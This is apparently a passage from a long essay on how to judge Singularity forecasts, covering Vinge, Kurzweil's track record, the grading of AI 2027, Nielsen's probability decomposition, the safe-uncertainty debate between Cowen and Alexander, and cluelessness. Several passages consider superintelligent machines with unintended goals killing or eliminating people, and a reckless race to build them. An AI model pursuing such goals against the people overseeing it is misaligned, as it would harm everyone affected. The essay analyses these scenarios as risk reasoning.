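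Vinge called this sign "a powerful clue", which seems too strong. Neural networks could have become the best way to build large systems and then stopped improving well short of human ability. If the sign had a 90% chance of appearing on the way to a Singularity and a 45% chance otherwise, seeing it would only double the odds of a Singularity.

He also described what we might see if no Singularity was coming. In 1993 he imagined hardware performance levelling off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work. Processor clock speeds did stop rising in about 2005, but manufacturers kept fitting more components onto each chip. In 1998 he suggested imagining that it is 2050, no Singularity has happened, and you have to write an essay explaining why this was obvious all along. His own suggested explanation was a joke law, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the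 effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware. Each tenfold improvement in hardware would then add the same fixed amount to the software's effectiveness.

Whether this law holds today depends on how one measures effectiveness. The model behind *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* assumes that each tenfold increase in the computing used for training adds the same number of points to an index of AI capabilities, as Murphy's Counterpoint requires. But the update also estimates that a leading AI company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points, so effectiveness measured in revenue is not growing logarithmically. Vinge admitted that he had given "effectiveness" no quantitative meaning, so we can't say whether this evidence against a Singularity has appeared.

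Another of his signs was that the best research organisations would no longer suffer crippling shortages of scientists and engineers. The obvious place to look is AI companies, where the evidence is about how much AI speeds up programmers. According to the same update, a METR study found speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR thought these figures were too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. A survey of Anthropic's staff in April 2026 gave an average speed-up of 4 times, though employees may well overestimate. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, puts the speed-up at 2 times.

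His forecast assumes that the speed-up minus 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to a speed-up of 20. If the speed-up was 2 in the summer of 2026, the figure after subtracting 1 must grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Starting from 1.04, it would take about 8.9 doublings, or 45 months. The uncertainty about today's speed-up therefore moves the date by two years. Even a true figure of 2 would not mean that the shortage was over, since a company whose programmers work twice as fast may still want more of them. This sign has begun to appear in one industry at most.

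Vinge's best-known sign was "true, persistent technological unemployment", as opposed to jobs moving between sectors. The evidence so far is mostly about young workers, and it is mixed. Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but the title of their study begins "No Widespread Displacement". In October the Banque de France, the French central bank, reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, but it detected no fall in total employment.

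Neither study found what Vinge described. A graduate who would once have become a programmer may have become a teacher instead of being unemployed. We would also expect an ordinary new technology to reduce employment in some occupations, so such a fall is hardly better evidence for a Singularity than for an ordinary technology.

The absence of mass unemployment wouldn't count for much against Vinge either. He expected the transition to be "superfast", while it takes years to tell whether unemployment is persistent. If AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it within months, it could do so before persistent unemployment appeared. Unemployment is a useful sign only if the transition is slow, which Vinge hoped for but didn't expect.

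### Hanson's complaint

Vinge offered these signs in passing while answering his critics. The milder claim he defended in 1998, that superhuman intelligence would make progress harder to understand, does not include a date, a speed or any such signs.

Hanson took Vinge's remarks about speed as a more definite claim, that progress speeds up as the processors that do the thinking get faster, and checked it against history. The growth of human societies had sped up enormously over a hundred thousand years, although brains ran no faster. Over the past century, computers had become vastly faster without much change in the rate of progress. Finney replied that computers might make little difference until their total power exceeded that of all human brains, which he expected within a few decades. That would explain why faster computers had not yet sped up progress, but it can also be tested later,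 because the explanation fails if computers pass that threshold and the rate of growth stays the same.

Hanson soon gave up. He complained that Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon superhuman minds would come and how fast the world would then change, but kept them out of his concept of the Singularity and would not defend them. The complaint is fair about the milder claim but not about the 1993 paper, which gave dates that could have proved wrong and still could. But Vinge never said how much a missed date or a missing sign would count against his claim, so readers have to judge that for themselves.

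### Sixty years of dates for AI

Many other people have predicted when human-level AI will arrive, and Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined their record in *How We're Predicting AI*. Two colleagues had searched the literature since 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, including 95 about when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year, using the midpoint when the forecaster had given a range.

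The predicted dates often differed by fifty years, but over a third of the forecasters expected AI 16 to 25 years after they made their predictions. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed much the same pattern. The same method reduces Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 to a single date, 2017, which was 24 years away when he wrote.

Repeatedly predicting that AI is twenty years away is a bad sign because the interval ought to shrink as time passes. If AI were going to arrive in 2030, a good forecaster would have said "sixty years" in 1970 and "twenty years" in 2010. People who say "twenty years" both times are probably not responding to evidence about the date.

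A popular explanation for such forecasts is that people predict exciting technology just in time to save their own lives. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, named this the Maes-Garreau law after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. Maes had compared several people's public predictions of mind uploading with the years in which they would turn seventy, and the dates matched, but nobody kept her data.

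Armstrong and Sotala checked the Maes-Garreau law on 55 predictions for which they could estimate how long the forecaster would live. Only 12, or 22%, fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a second check on a version of the same data. If the law were true, older forecasters should expect AI much sooner than younger ones, but the correlation between age and predicted waiting time was −0.017, practically zero. The law might still hold for predictions about uploading, since a copy of your brain might save you from death more directly than AI would.

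Vinge noticed another form of wishful thinking in himself when he read Yudkowsky's 1998 comment, which argued that the Singularity was both good and almost inevitable. He felt strongly drawn to agree, and then remembered that many successful ideologies had combined those two claims, whether or not they were true.

The best-known finding of the 2012 study, that experts' predicted dates looked just like everyone else's, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data did not record who was an expert. The study had used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, so the same person could appear in both groups, as Kurzweil, Good and Moravec all did. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and pointed out that Grace could find the error only because he and Armstrong had published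 their data. Their 2014 paper had already repeated the finding.

When Armstrong sorted the forecasters properly, 54% of the predictions by people working specifically on human-level AI put it 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27% of those by other AI researchers. The first group may have known more, or they may have chosen the field because they were optimistic. We can't tell from the data which explanation is right, and there are too few predictions in each group to conclude much more.

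Armstrong and Sotala also explained why such dates are hard to get right. People can predict "grind", which takes steady work and money, but not "insight", which depends on ideas that nobody has had yet. Their example of a problem requiring insight was the Riemann hypothesis, and they took its age as a sign that a solution was probably not close. Alpöge proved it with Claude in November 2026, 14 years after they wrote. A proof that soon was unlikely but not astonishing. If 2012 was a random point in the time between the problem's statement and its solution, and the problem was already 153 years old, the chance of a solution within the next 14 years was 14/(153 + 14), or about 8%.

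### How well Kurzweil did

Unlike most futurists, Kurzweil has made many predictions with dates. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099, and several people have since graded its predictions.

Armstrong and colleagues organised the most careful grading of Kurzweil's predictions. They divided his predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and gave them to nine volunteers in random order, so a volunteer who stopped early would still have judged a fair sample. The volunteers counted a statement as true if it had come true by 2011, which allowed Kurzweil two extra years. Later, 34 other volunteers graded 105 statements about 2019.

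| Who graded | What they graded | Right or mostly right | Wrong or mostly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, in 2010 | 108 predictions for 2009 | 94% | 6% |
| Kurzweil, later | 147 predictions for 2009 | 86% | 14% |
| Nine volunteers | 172 statements about 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| 34 volunteers | 105 statements about 2019 | about 24% | about 65% |

The volunteers could not decide about the rest. Whether 42% is a good score depends on how surprising the statements were in 1999. If a well-informed person would have given them a 20% chance on average, Kurzweil did very well, but if 50%, he did rather badly. Armstrong and colleagues thought the score impressive because many of the statements were quite specific, though they admitted that this is hard to judge in hindsight. They took the score as support for his model, in which computing improves exponentially, but not for his judgement. Kurzweil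 scored himself at 86%, which suggests that he is not learning much from his mistakes.

In IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010), the science journalist John Rennie objected that most of Kurzweil's predictions come with "so many loopholes that they border on the unfalsifiable." In 2005, for example, Kurzweil predicted that computers would disappear by 2010 because they would be small enough to embed in clothing and our surroundings. Taken literally, this was false. One could defend the prediction by saying that smartphones had replaced computers, but people in the audience in 2005 already had smartphones. On that reading, the prediction was bound to come true whether or not Kurzweil understood technology, so its success is no evidence that he did.

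Kurzweil had already answered similar criticism from the blogger Michael Anissimov, who listed seven predictions that seemed to have failed. He replied that it was unfair to single out seven of his 108 predictions, and that reviews should avoid "myopic interpretations" of his words and of the present. He defended his prediction about displays built into glasses by saying he had never claimed they would be common. He also objected to the Spectrum article when it came out, emphasizing the word "foolproof", which an editor had inserted by mistake.

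He had a point about the seven, since a critic who picks only failures learns nothing about the success rate. But his other defences were inconsistent. He asked critics not to read him too literally, then relied on his exact wording when it helped him. When Fortune (2017) later asked him for a failed prediction, he named self-driving cars, but added that the prediction was "not completely wrong", because a few experimental ones had existed in 2009.

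A forecaster can avoid such arguments by agreeing on the terms beforehand. Kurzweil did this when he bet Mitchell Kapor, a software pioneer, that a machine would be able to pass as human by 2029. They put up $20,000, and neither can now change what counts as passing. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027 a more exact definition, so that everyone can tell whether it has come true. It puts the chance of the forecast coming true under that definition at about 6%.

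### AI 2027 after a year and a half

More recent forecasters have often made their claims easier to check. AI 2027 describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over its programming and then its research, and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that specific hypotheses are worth working out in detail even when any particular one is unlikely.

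AI Futures Project graded its predictions for 2025 the following February. It compared how fast each quantity had changed with the pace in the story, and found that overall progress was about 65% as fast. The results varied widely. The project had expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, to rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annual revenue, at about $20 billion, slightly exceeded the predicted $18 billion. Most of the story's descriptions also held up, though the race was closer than predicted. OpenBrain's rivals were three to nine months behind in the story, but the real gap was two months at most.

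The overall figure of 65% is an average over categories of prediction. Averaging over the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, but seven of those are about computing power, which the authors did not want to dominate the result. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put the pace at 70 to 90%. It also reported that some predictions were clearly wrong. China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort, AI companies were less secure than in the story, and the public was paying less attention to AI than predicted.

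Others have reached similar verdicts. *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026) follows 53 predictions from the story. In April 2026 it classed 27 of them as confirmed, ahead or on track, which is 61% of the 44 that could be tested by then. Forecasters at the company FutureSearch had studied the authors' models before publication and concluded that progress would be slower. A year later, FutureSearch (2026) wrote that many of the story's predictions "seem scarily close to our reality". This is stronger evidence than the authors' praise of their own work, because FutureSearch had expected slower progress.

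The weakness of grading by pace is that if forecasters can always stretch a scenario's calendar, a late event counts as slow progress and never as a mistake. AI Futures Project partly avoids this by turning the pace into new dates. In its scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, this would happen 32 to 51 months after publication, from late 2027 to the middle of 2029. If no such change has happened by 2030, the project can't say that the scenario is on track at 65% of its pace.

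They have also revised their forecasts publicly. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Changing a forecast in response to new evidence is sensible, but graders must then score the forecast people made at the time, not the latest version.

*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay that predicted human-level AI by 2027. It finds three of the essay's eight main predictions on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to judge. The wrong prediction was that freely available models would fade away. The scorecard also states in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict, which makes it harder for the grader to make excuses later.

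### What success beforehand shows about afterwards

AI 2027 has two endings. In one, the machines kill nearly everybody, and in the other, people bring them under control. The endings share the same history until late in 2027, so every event before then has the same probability under both, and *p* equals *q* in the formula for evidence. Even if the story's predictions of revenue and test scores for that period are accurate, we can't use them to judge which ending is more likely.

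A correct prediction about earlier events can still support a claim about the later world if that claim depends on those events. Suppose you give a 50% chance that AI will automate AI research by 2030, and a 40% chance that if it does, everyone will become rich within ten years. If you see no other way for everyone to become rich in that time, your probability that they will is 20%. It rises to 40% if AI automates the research by 2030. More evidence that the research has been automated can't raise it further, because the remaining doubt is about what happens next. If AI has not automated the research by 2030, the probability falls to zero.

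A forecaster's good record might also show skill that carries over to other questions, but that depends on the skill. Kurzweil's successes came mostly from extending trends in computing. When Fortune asked him why people had failed to foresee Donald Trump's election as president, he replied, "He's not technology." Much of what we want to know about a world with superintelligence, such as who will hold power, is also not a question about technology.

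The weak unpredictability claim can be tested before the Singularity. If more capable AI makes the future harder to foresee, forecasts for the coming year should get worse as AI improves. A series of forecasts that always look one year ahead would suit this test. Comparing Kurzweil's scores for 2009 and 2019 would not help, because he made both sets of predictions in 1999 and had to look twice as far ahead for the second. The annual State of AI Report has published one-year forecasts since 2018, and by its own grading, 33 of its 69 forecasts came true, 13 partly did and 23 failed.

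That is about nine forecasts a year, too few to reveal a trend quickly. Even if the true success rate fell from 60% to 40%, we would need about five years of forecasts from before the fall and five from after it to be reasonably sure the difference was not luck. The forecasters would also have to keep choosing questions that were equally hard for their time.

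## What to believe and do when the outcome is unknown

Learning whether the future is getting harder to predict could take a decade of forecasts, but people have to decide now how seriously to take the Singularity. Michael Nielsen had met intelligent people who were certain the idea was nonsense, and others who were just as certain it should be one of humanity's central concerns. In *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?* (2011), he tried to work out which views someone could hold without claiming to know more than anyone did.

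He divided Vinge's story into three events:

- A: within a century, people build computers of at least human intelligence.
- B: those computers rapidly and repeatedly improve themselves, until they are far more intelligent than people.
- C: the world changes so much that it becomes unrecognisable.

In this story C can happen only if B does, and B only if A does. The probability of C is therefore

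P(C) = P(C|B) × P(B|A) × P(A),

where P(C|B) means the probability of C if B happens. Nielsen did not argue for particular values. He proposed a range for each factor, from the lowest figure a reasonable sceptic could give to the highest a reasonable enthusiast could give, and then a narrower range for people with moderate views.

| Factor | Widest reasonable range | Moderate range |
|---|---|---|
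| A | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| B, if A happens | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| C, if B happens | 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.3 to 0.8 |
| All three | 0.2% to 73% | about 1% to 51% |

Nielsen did not take seriously anyone who put the probability of A at only 1%. He argued that being that sure would require a deep understanding of how human thought works and why computers cannot match it, which nobody had. He thought 99% was just as hard to defend, because an unknown obstacle might lie ahead or civilisation might suffer a major setback first. He also cited a 1960 experiment in which people who were completely certain that they could spell a word got it right only 80% of the time. He concluded that confidently dismissing the Singularity takes as much knowledge as confidently believing in it. Even the most extreme sceptic he considered ended up with one chance in 500, which he thought was "edging into the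 realm of a serious possibility".

Ignorance can justify a low probability for a very specific claim, such as that one particular lottery ticket will win. Nielsen's claim A is much less specific. It leaves open who builds the machines, how they work and when in the century they arrive, so a sceptic needs a reason to think all these routes will fail.

### What the multiplication can hide

The answer also depends on how many stages one lists. If Nielsen had split the same story into six stages and allowed each a probability of 0.1 to 0.9, his widest range would have run from one in a million to 53%. Yudkowsky uses the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for reaching a small number by multiplying the probabilities of many stages. His main example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave Trump a 50% chance of clearing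 each, and put his overall chance at 2%. After Trump had cleared four, Silver's method still put his chance at only 25%, while prediction markets put it at 74%.

Yudkowsky blames three habits. People forget that the outcome may be reached by routes that skip some stages. They avoid extreme probabilities such as 98%, even when a stage warrants one. When they estimate the probability of a later stage, they fail to imagine how much they would have learned if all the earlier ones had happened.

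The last mistake is easy to make even if you know the rule. Say you think there is a 20% chance that intelligence is easy to engineer. If it is easy, A has a 90% chance of happening, and B has a 90% chance once A has happened. If it is hard, both chances are 10%. The overall probability of A is then 26%. If you used 26% for B as well, you would get about 7% for the two together. But if A happened, you would learn that intelligence is probably easy to engineer, which would raise the probability of B to about 65%. The probability of both is therefore about 17%.

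The example Yudkowsky scorned most was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, freezing dead people in the hope of reviving them later, would work. Kaufman replied that each of his figures already assumed success at the earlier stages, and that he had considered other routes and found them much less likely. He wanted to see more cases before anyone called the method a fallacy. Another reader recalled that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, used the method all the time. The multiplication is sound, and Nielsen's formula uses the right conditional probabilities, so any bias must come from the figures or from routes that the formula omits.

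Nielsen's formula omits some routes to an unrecognisable world (C). Rapid self-improvement (B) could begin before human-level AI (A), because a machine might be superhuman at AI research while remaining worse than people at other things. Huge numbers of human-level machines might also transform the world without improving themselves quickly. Suppose A has a probability of 0.5, B has 0.5 if A happens, and C has 0.55 if both happen. The formula gives about 14%. If human-level AI without rapid self-improvement has a 20% chance of producing an unrecognisable world, the total rises to about 19%.

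The evidence of 2026 bears mostly on A. Nielsen's century runs until 2111, and in its first fifteen years AI has learned to prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. If this much progress was ten times as likely in a world where A happens by 2111 as in one where it doesn't, a sceptic who gave A a 20% chance in 2011 should now give it about 71%. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander (2026) uses a more practical standard, AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045.

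The evidence for B is weaker, because people still direct AI research and estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers differ widely. B also requires the improvements to be rapid and to continue far past human level, which nobody has seen. If the sceptic raises A to 71% but keeps the lowest moderate figures for the other two factors, the probability of the Singularity rises only from about 1% to 4%.

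One can also accept A and doubt C. According to New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen expects AI to raise economic growth only from about 2% to about 2.5% a year because of "human bottlenecks". Over a century, that would make the economy 12 times its present size instead of 7. Rich countries have grown that fast before without ending the human era.

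### Cowen's case for taking the plunge

This forecast is rather exact, but it is consistent with Cowen's scepticism about foreseeing what AI will do, which concerns longer periods. In Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), he allowed that people can predict the short-term effects of a radical technology, though imperfectly, but denied that anyone can predict the later ones. Nobody who saw the first printing presses had any real idea that they would help bring about modern science or one day print the works of Lenin and Hitler.

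Cowen therefore refused to answer arguments for existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or some equally permanent disaster) point by point. He recommended "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario, including extinction, is unlikely. He especially distrusted gloomy arguments because it is easy to describe how everything might be destroyed but hard to describe how a strange new society would work. He thought that people who argue about an unknown future for long enough will therefore talk themselves into pessimism. He still favoured work on making AI safe, and had funded some of it.

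His best argument that "we should take the plunge" is that people would face radical uncertainty even without AI. He imagined a reader asking whether he would board a plane without knowing whether it could land, and he answered that nobody can stay on the ground. Most living Americans have known only a period of American dominance and slow technological change, and he expected that period to end soon with or without AI. He argued that AI at least offered large benefits, including help against other existential risks. He also thought China would go ahead if America waited, and he saw no prospect of an international agreement.

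### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Scott Alexander answered in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to conclude that a situation will be fine because it is completely uncertain. If astronomers saw a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, nobody would treat not knowing what to expect as a reason to relax. Alexander put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at 33%, so he thought people would probably survive, but he objected to inferring safety from uncertainty.

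Alexander had trouble finding a stronger version of Cowen's argument, and considered three. One relies on past frequencies, since none of the perhaps a hundred major inventions since agriculture killed everybody. Alexander replied that a more intelligent species of early human has succeeded a less intelligent one about a dozen times, and the older species died out each time. The estimated risk is near 0% if AI is like the inventions and near 100% if it is like the more intelligent species, so we need an argument about which it resembles.

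Another version is to count scenarios. If extinction is one of a hundred possible futures, perhaps it has a 1% chance. Alexander pointed out that, by that reasoning, we could make the starship safer by thinking of more things that friendly aliens might want. The last version is to treat anything unproven as false. He recalled doctors who, early in the coronavirus pandemic, concluded that the virus did not spread between people because no studies had been done on whether it did.

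Alexander was right about these three versions, and Cowen's remark that all the possibilities are distant can be read as the second. But Alexander did not answer Cowen's best argument. Cowen had compared two uncertain futures and preferred the one with more benefits, without concluding that AI was safe. That would be a sensible way to choose if we really could not tell which future was more dangerous.

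However, the comparison needs more foresight than radical agnosticism allows. Suppose a century without advanced AI has a 10% chance of catastrophe, and AI would halve this risk but add one of its own. AI then makes the century safer only if the added risk is below about 5%. As Alexander complained, we cannot tell from the phrase "distant possibility" whether it is above or below 5%. Cowen also wrote that the good from AI would considerably outweigh the bad. He may well be right, but this is a long-term forecast about a radical technology.

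In *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, Aschenbrenner rejects both "shut it all down" and "just go for it". He compares them to the two loud camps of the coronavirus pandemic, one for permanent lockdown and one for letting the virus spread. He thinks the better course was to produce vaccines as fast as possible and take precautions in the meantime, and he wants a similar crash programme to make powerful AI safe.

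Cowen's point about rivals is harder to dismiss. He argued again in March 2026, in The Free Press, that America's enemies would not slow down even if its government did. But if he is right that nobody will slow down, each country has a stronger motive to hurry, which makes the race more dangerous. In 1998 Vinge imagined two hostile states, each convinced that whoever reached superintelligence first would win permanently. He pictured the race coming down to a few final hours in which both sides took enormous risks, and wrote that it "might be a real extinction event".

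Cowen has since challenged people who fear AI to say what investors should do about it. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, reports that such people have mostly given him optimistic investment advice, such as buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, and that it paid off well. This advice is consistent with their fear. If AI has an 80% chance of doubling a share's price and a 20% chance of killing everyone, the share is still a good buy, because the investor would have no use for the money if he were dead. Share prices are therefore a poor measure of how likely investors think extinction is.

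### From uncertainty to doom

People can make the same mistake in the other direction. Someone might argue that a superintelligence will almost certainly destroy us because it could have any of countless goals, hardly any of them include human welfare, and we have no idea which one it will have. This treats every possible goal as equally likely, just as the optimistic argument about the starship treats every story as equally likely. Most ways of piling up steel do not make a bridge, but an engineer who knows nothing about a particular bridge cannot conclude from this that it will fall, because somebody designed it and may have designed it well. Similarly, companies train AI systems towards particular goals, so anyone making a serious case for doom has to show that the training will fail, and how badly.

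Alexander suggested, as a neutral starting point, giving a probability of 50% to any statement you know nothing about, such as "bloxors are greeblic", and requiring a specific argument for any other figure. This works for a single meaningless sentence, but it doesn't work for several statements that exclude one another. If "AI will kill everyone", "AI will make everyone rich" and "AI will change very little" each get 50%, the total is 150%.

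Dividing the probability equally among the outcomes removes the contradiction, but then each outcome's probability depends on how many are listed, since two outcomes get 50% each and four get 25%. Choosing the list more carefully doesn't solve the problem, because sometimes there are two equally natural ways to describe the same ignorance.

Suppose all you know about the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence is that it will take between one and ten years. If you treat every duration in that range as equally likely, the chance that it takes less than two years is 1/9, or 11%. But you could also describe the transition by its speed, which would be between a tenth of the distance per year and the whole distance per year. If you treat every speed in that range as equally likely, the chance that the transition takes less than two years is 0.5/0.9, or 56%. Someone could present either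 calculation as assuming nothing beyond the original range, yet the second probability is five times the first.

Ignorance alone doesn't justify any particular probability of catastrophe, whether 1%, 50% or 99%. But people can try several starting probabilities and check whether the choice changes what they should do. If one person starts at 1% and another at 50%, and both then see evidence that is ten times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it is not, they end up at about 9% and 91%. Despite this gap, they might both support the same safety tests for new AI systems. They need to agree on a starting point only for decisions where the right action differs between 9% and 91%.

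### Steering what nobody can foresee

Bostrom pointed out in 1998 that the strong unpredictability claim would make all such decisions pointless. If we can know nothing useful in advance about the post-Singularity world, we cannot know how anything we do now will affect it, so we would have "no reason to try to make the singularity happen in a ...". As far as we could tell, it would make no difference whether a careful team or a reckless one built the first superintelligence.

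Someone who believes the strong claim cannot recommend hurrying towards the Singularity because of the good it will do, or delaying it because of the harm. That may be discouraging, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. If a believer still cares who builds superintelligence and how, he apparently thinks he knows something about what would follow.

We also need less foresight to influence an outcome than to predict it. A doctor cannot predict which of her patients will get lung cancer, but she can still advise them because she knows that smoking makes it more likely. Similarly, we might be unable to predict what the post-Singularity world will be like and still have good reason to think that testing a machine's goals before giving it power makes a good outcome more likely. The weak unpredictability claim is compatible with this kind of knowledge.

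Vinge described the future beyond the Singularity as hidden behind an opaque wall, but he still called speculation about superhumans a matter of life and death if the transition was slow. If change takes years, people will see early versions of the new minds and can alter their plans, and those who have already thought about what to look for will react sooner. Vinge expected a fast transition, though, and in that case the argument for thinking ahead is arguably stronger. If everything happens in a week, people will have to rely on whatever they have already prepared.

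### Cluelessness

Philosophers call a more general form of Bostrom's worry cluelessness. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman attacked the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. He imagined a bandit in southern Germany in about 100 BC who spares a pregnant woman, a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. The bandit could not have known this, and Lenman argued that we are all in his position. Almost anything we do affects who meets whom and which children are born, and the effects spread through all later generations. The consequences we can foresee are a tiny part of the total, so he thought we could not use them to judge which act has the best consequences overall.

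Hilary Greaves replied in *Cluelessness* (2016) that many such cases are harmless. If you help an old woman across the road, you delay some drivers and so change who is born later. One of those people might become a tyrant, but so might one of the people who would have been born if you had walked past. You have no reason to think either outcome more likely, so the unknown effects cancel out in your expectations, and you may act on the effect you can foresee, which is that she gets across safely. Equal odds are reasonable here because the two cases mirror each other exactly, whereas different futures after a Singularity do not.

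Greaves thought the real trouble came from decisions where we have definite reasons on both sides and cannot weigh them against each other. Her example was donating for malaria nets. The nets save children's lives, which also changes the size of later populations, and there are arguments both that this population change will be good in the long run and that it will be bad. These arguments are different in kind, so they do not simply cancel out.

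Most decisions about AI are of this harder sort. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, describes one. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in the summer of 2026, announced at once that he was giving up mathematical research to work on AI safety, and in September he set up the Mathematical AI Safety Institute. Gowers joined its scientific advisory panel. He is not an expert and was less worried than Tsimerman, but he did not know how worried he ought to be, and with so much at stake he wanted as many people as possible to think about it seriously. If mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, he wrote, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. (This takes 0.1% to mean a tenth of a percentage point. A cut of one part in a thousand in a risk of 10% would save a tenth as many.)

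Someone who worries about cluelessness will ask how Gowers knows that the research would lower the risk. The research might reveal faults in AI systems before they do harm, but it might also make the systems reliable enough for companies to sell more of them and build the next ones sooner. In a simple case, the institute either lowers the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point or raises it by the same amount. It then saves 3.3 million lives on average if the chance of harm is 30%, but causes 1.6 million deaths on average if the chance is 60%. A person who can say only that the chance is between 30% and 60% does not know whether to support the institute.

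He can still try to reduce his ignorance by studying how earlier safety research affected the pace of AI development, which might narrow the range until it no longer included 50%. Gowers's inference from "I don't know" to "more people should study this" is therefore sound as long as study can change what we would do, whether or not we think catastrophe is likely. Refusing to act doesn't avoid cluelessness either, because doing nothing also has unknown effects on everyone who comes later.

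### Acting without a forecast

In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, part of a public dispute with Alexander, Pinker (2026) distinguishes AI safety from AI doom. This distinction helps because people can often agree on precautions without agreeing on a forecast. Mitchell Porter, another of the 1998 commenters, proposed looking for such precautions by collecting every scenario one can find, including those in which no Singularity happens, and identifying the assumptions on which they differ. Each assumption becomes a question with its own axis in a table. Each cell is then a possible set of answers, and an empty cell is a kind of future that nobody has described.

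Vinge liked the idea, though he noted that planners sometimes do better to focus on three or four scenarios. A matrix of ten yes-or-no questions has 1,024 cells, but two questions are enough to illustrate the method.

| | Gradual transition | Sudden transition |
|---|---|---|
| The machines have the goals their makers intended | People have time to argue about how to share the gains. | Whoever controls the machines becomes very powerful before others can react. |
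| The machines have other goals | Weaker machines reveal the problem while people can still correct it. | People may not get a second chance. |

This table is useful even without probabilities for its cells. Practice at finding and fixing faults in today's AI systems is most valuable if the transition is gradual and the machines have unintended goals. If the transition is sudden, the lessons from that practice may no longer apply. Laws that stop any one person from commanding a powerful AI matter most if the transition is sudden and the machines obey. Better protection of hospitals and power stations against hacking helps somewhat in all four cells and would be worth having even without a Singularity. Precautions like this are a good place to start when people can't agree on the odds.

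Avoiding irreversible steps also makes sense, at least while there is more to learn. Suppose a new AI system has a 5% chance of being unsafe, and would bring benefits worth 100 if safe but do damage worth 1,000 if unsafe. Releasing it now is worth 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000, or 45 on average, so release looks worthwhile. But if a year of testing would show for certain whether the system was safe, and the delay reduced the benefits by a tenth, waiting would be worth 0.95 × 90, or 85.5.

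Waiting is not always better. If the tests reveal nothing and the company releases the system anyway, the year's delay lowers the value from 45 to 35.5. If a rival releases an equally dangerous system in the meantime, waiting does not prevent the damage, which is Cowen's objection. Some people may also die during the year whom the system could have helped cure. So keeping options open is a good policy to the extent that people use the time to learn something and can get their rivals to wait too.

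A society can also prepare to recover from harms it has not predicted. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call this resilience the most neglected defence against the risks of AI. A country with spare generating capacity, copies of its important records and good systems for detecting new diseases will cope better with an attack or an accident, whether a person or a machine caused it.

The same approach works for jobs. Cowen told an audience in May 2026 that AI "will not bring mass unemployment" but will change most jobs, and he thought Manhattan lawyers and consultants had more to fear than truck drivers (Fortune, 2026). Others expect machines to replace most workers. A government can insure people against a sudden loss of income without deciding who is right, because the insurance would cover the lawyers if Cowen is right and nearly everybody if the others are. To afford the second case, the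 government would probably have to find a way to tax the income machines generate.

Resilience has limits too. Spare power stations help against a criminal with a clever program, and may help against a machine somewhat more capable than people. They would be of little use against a superintelligence that wanted to eliminate people and could get around every defence people had thought of. To guard against that, people have to rely on what they do before anyone builds one.
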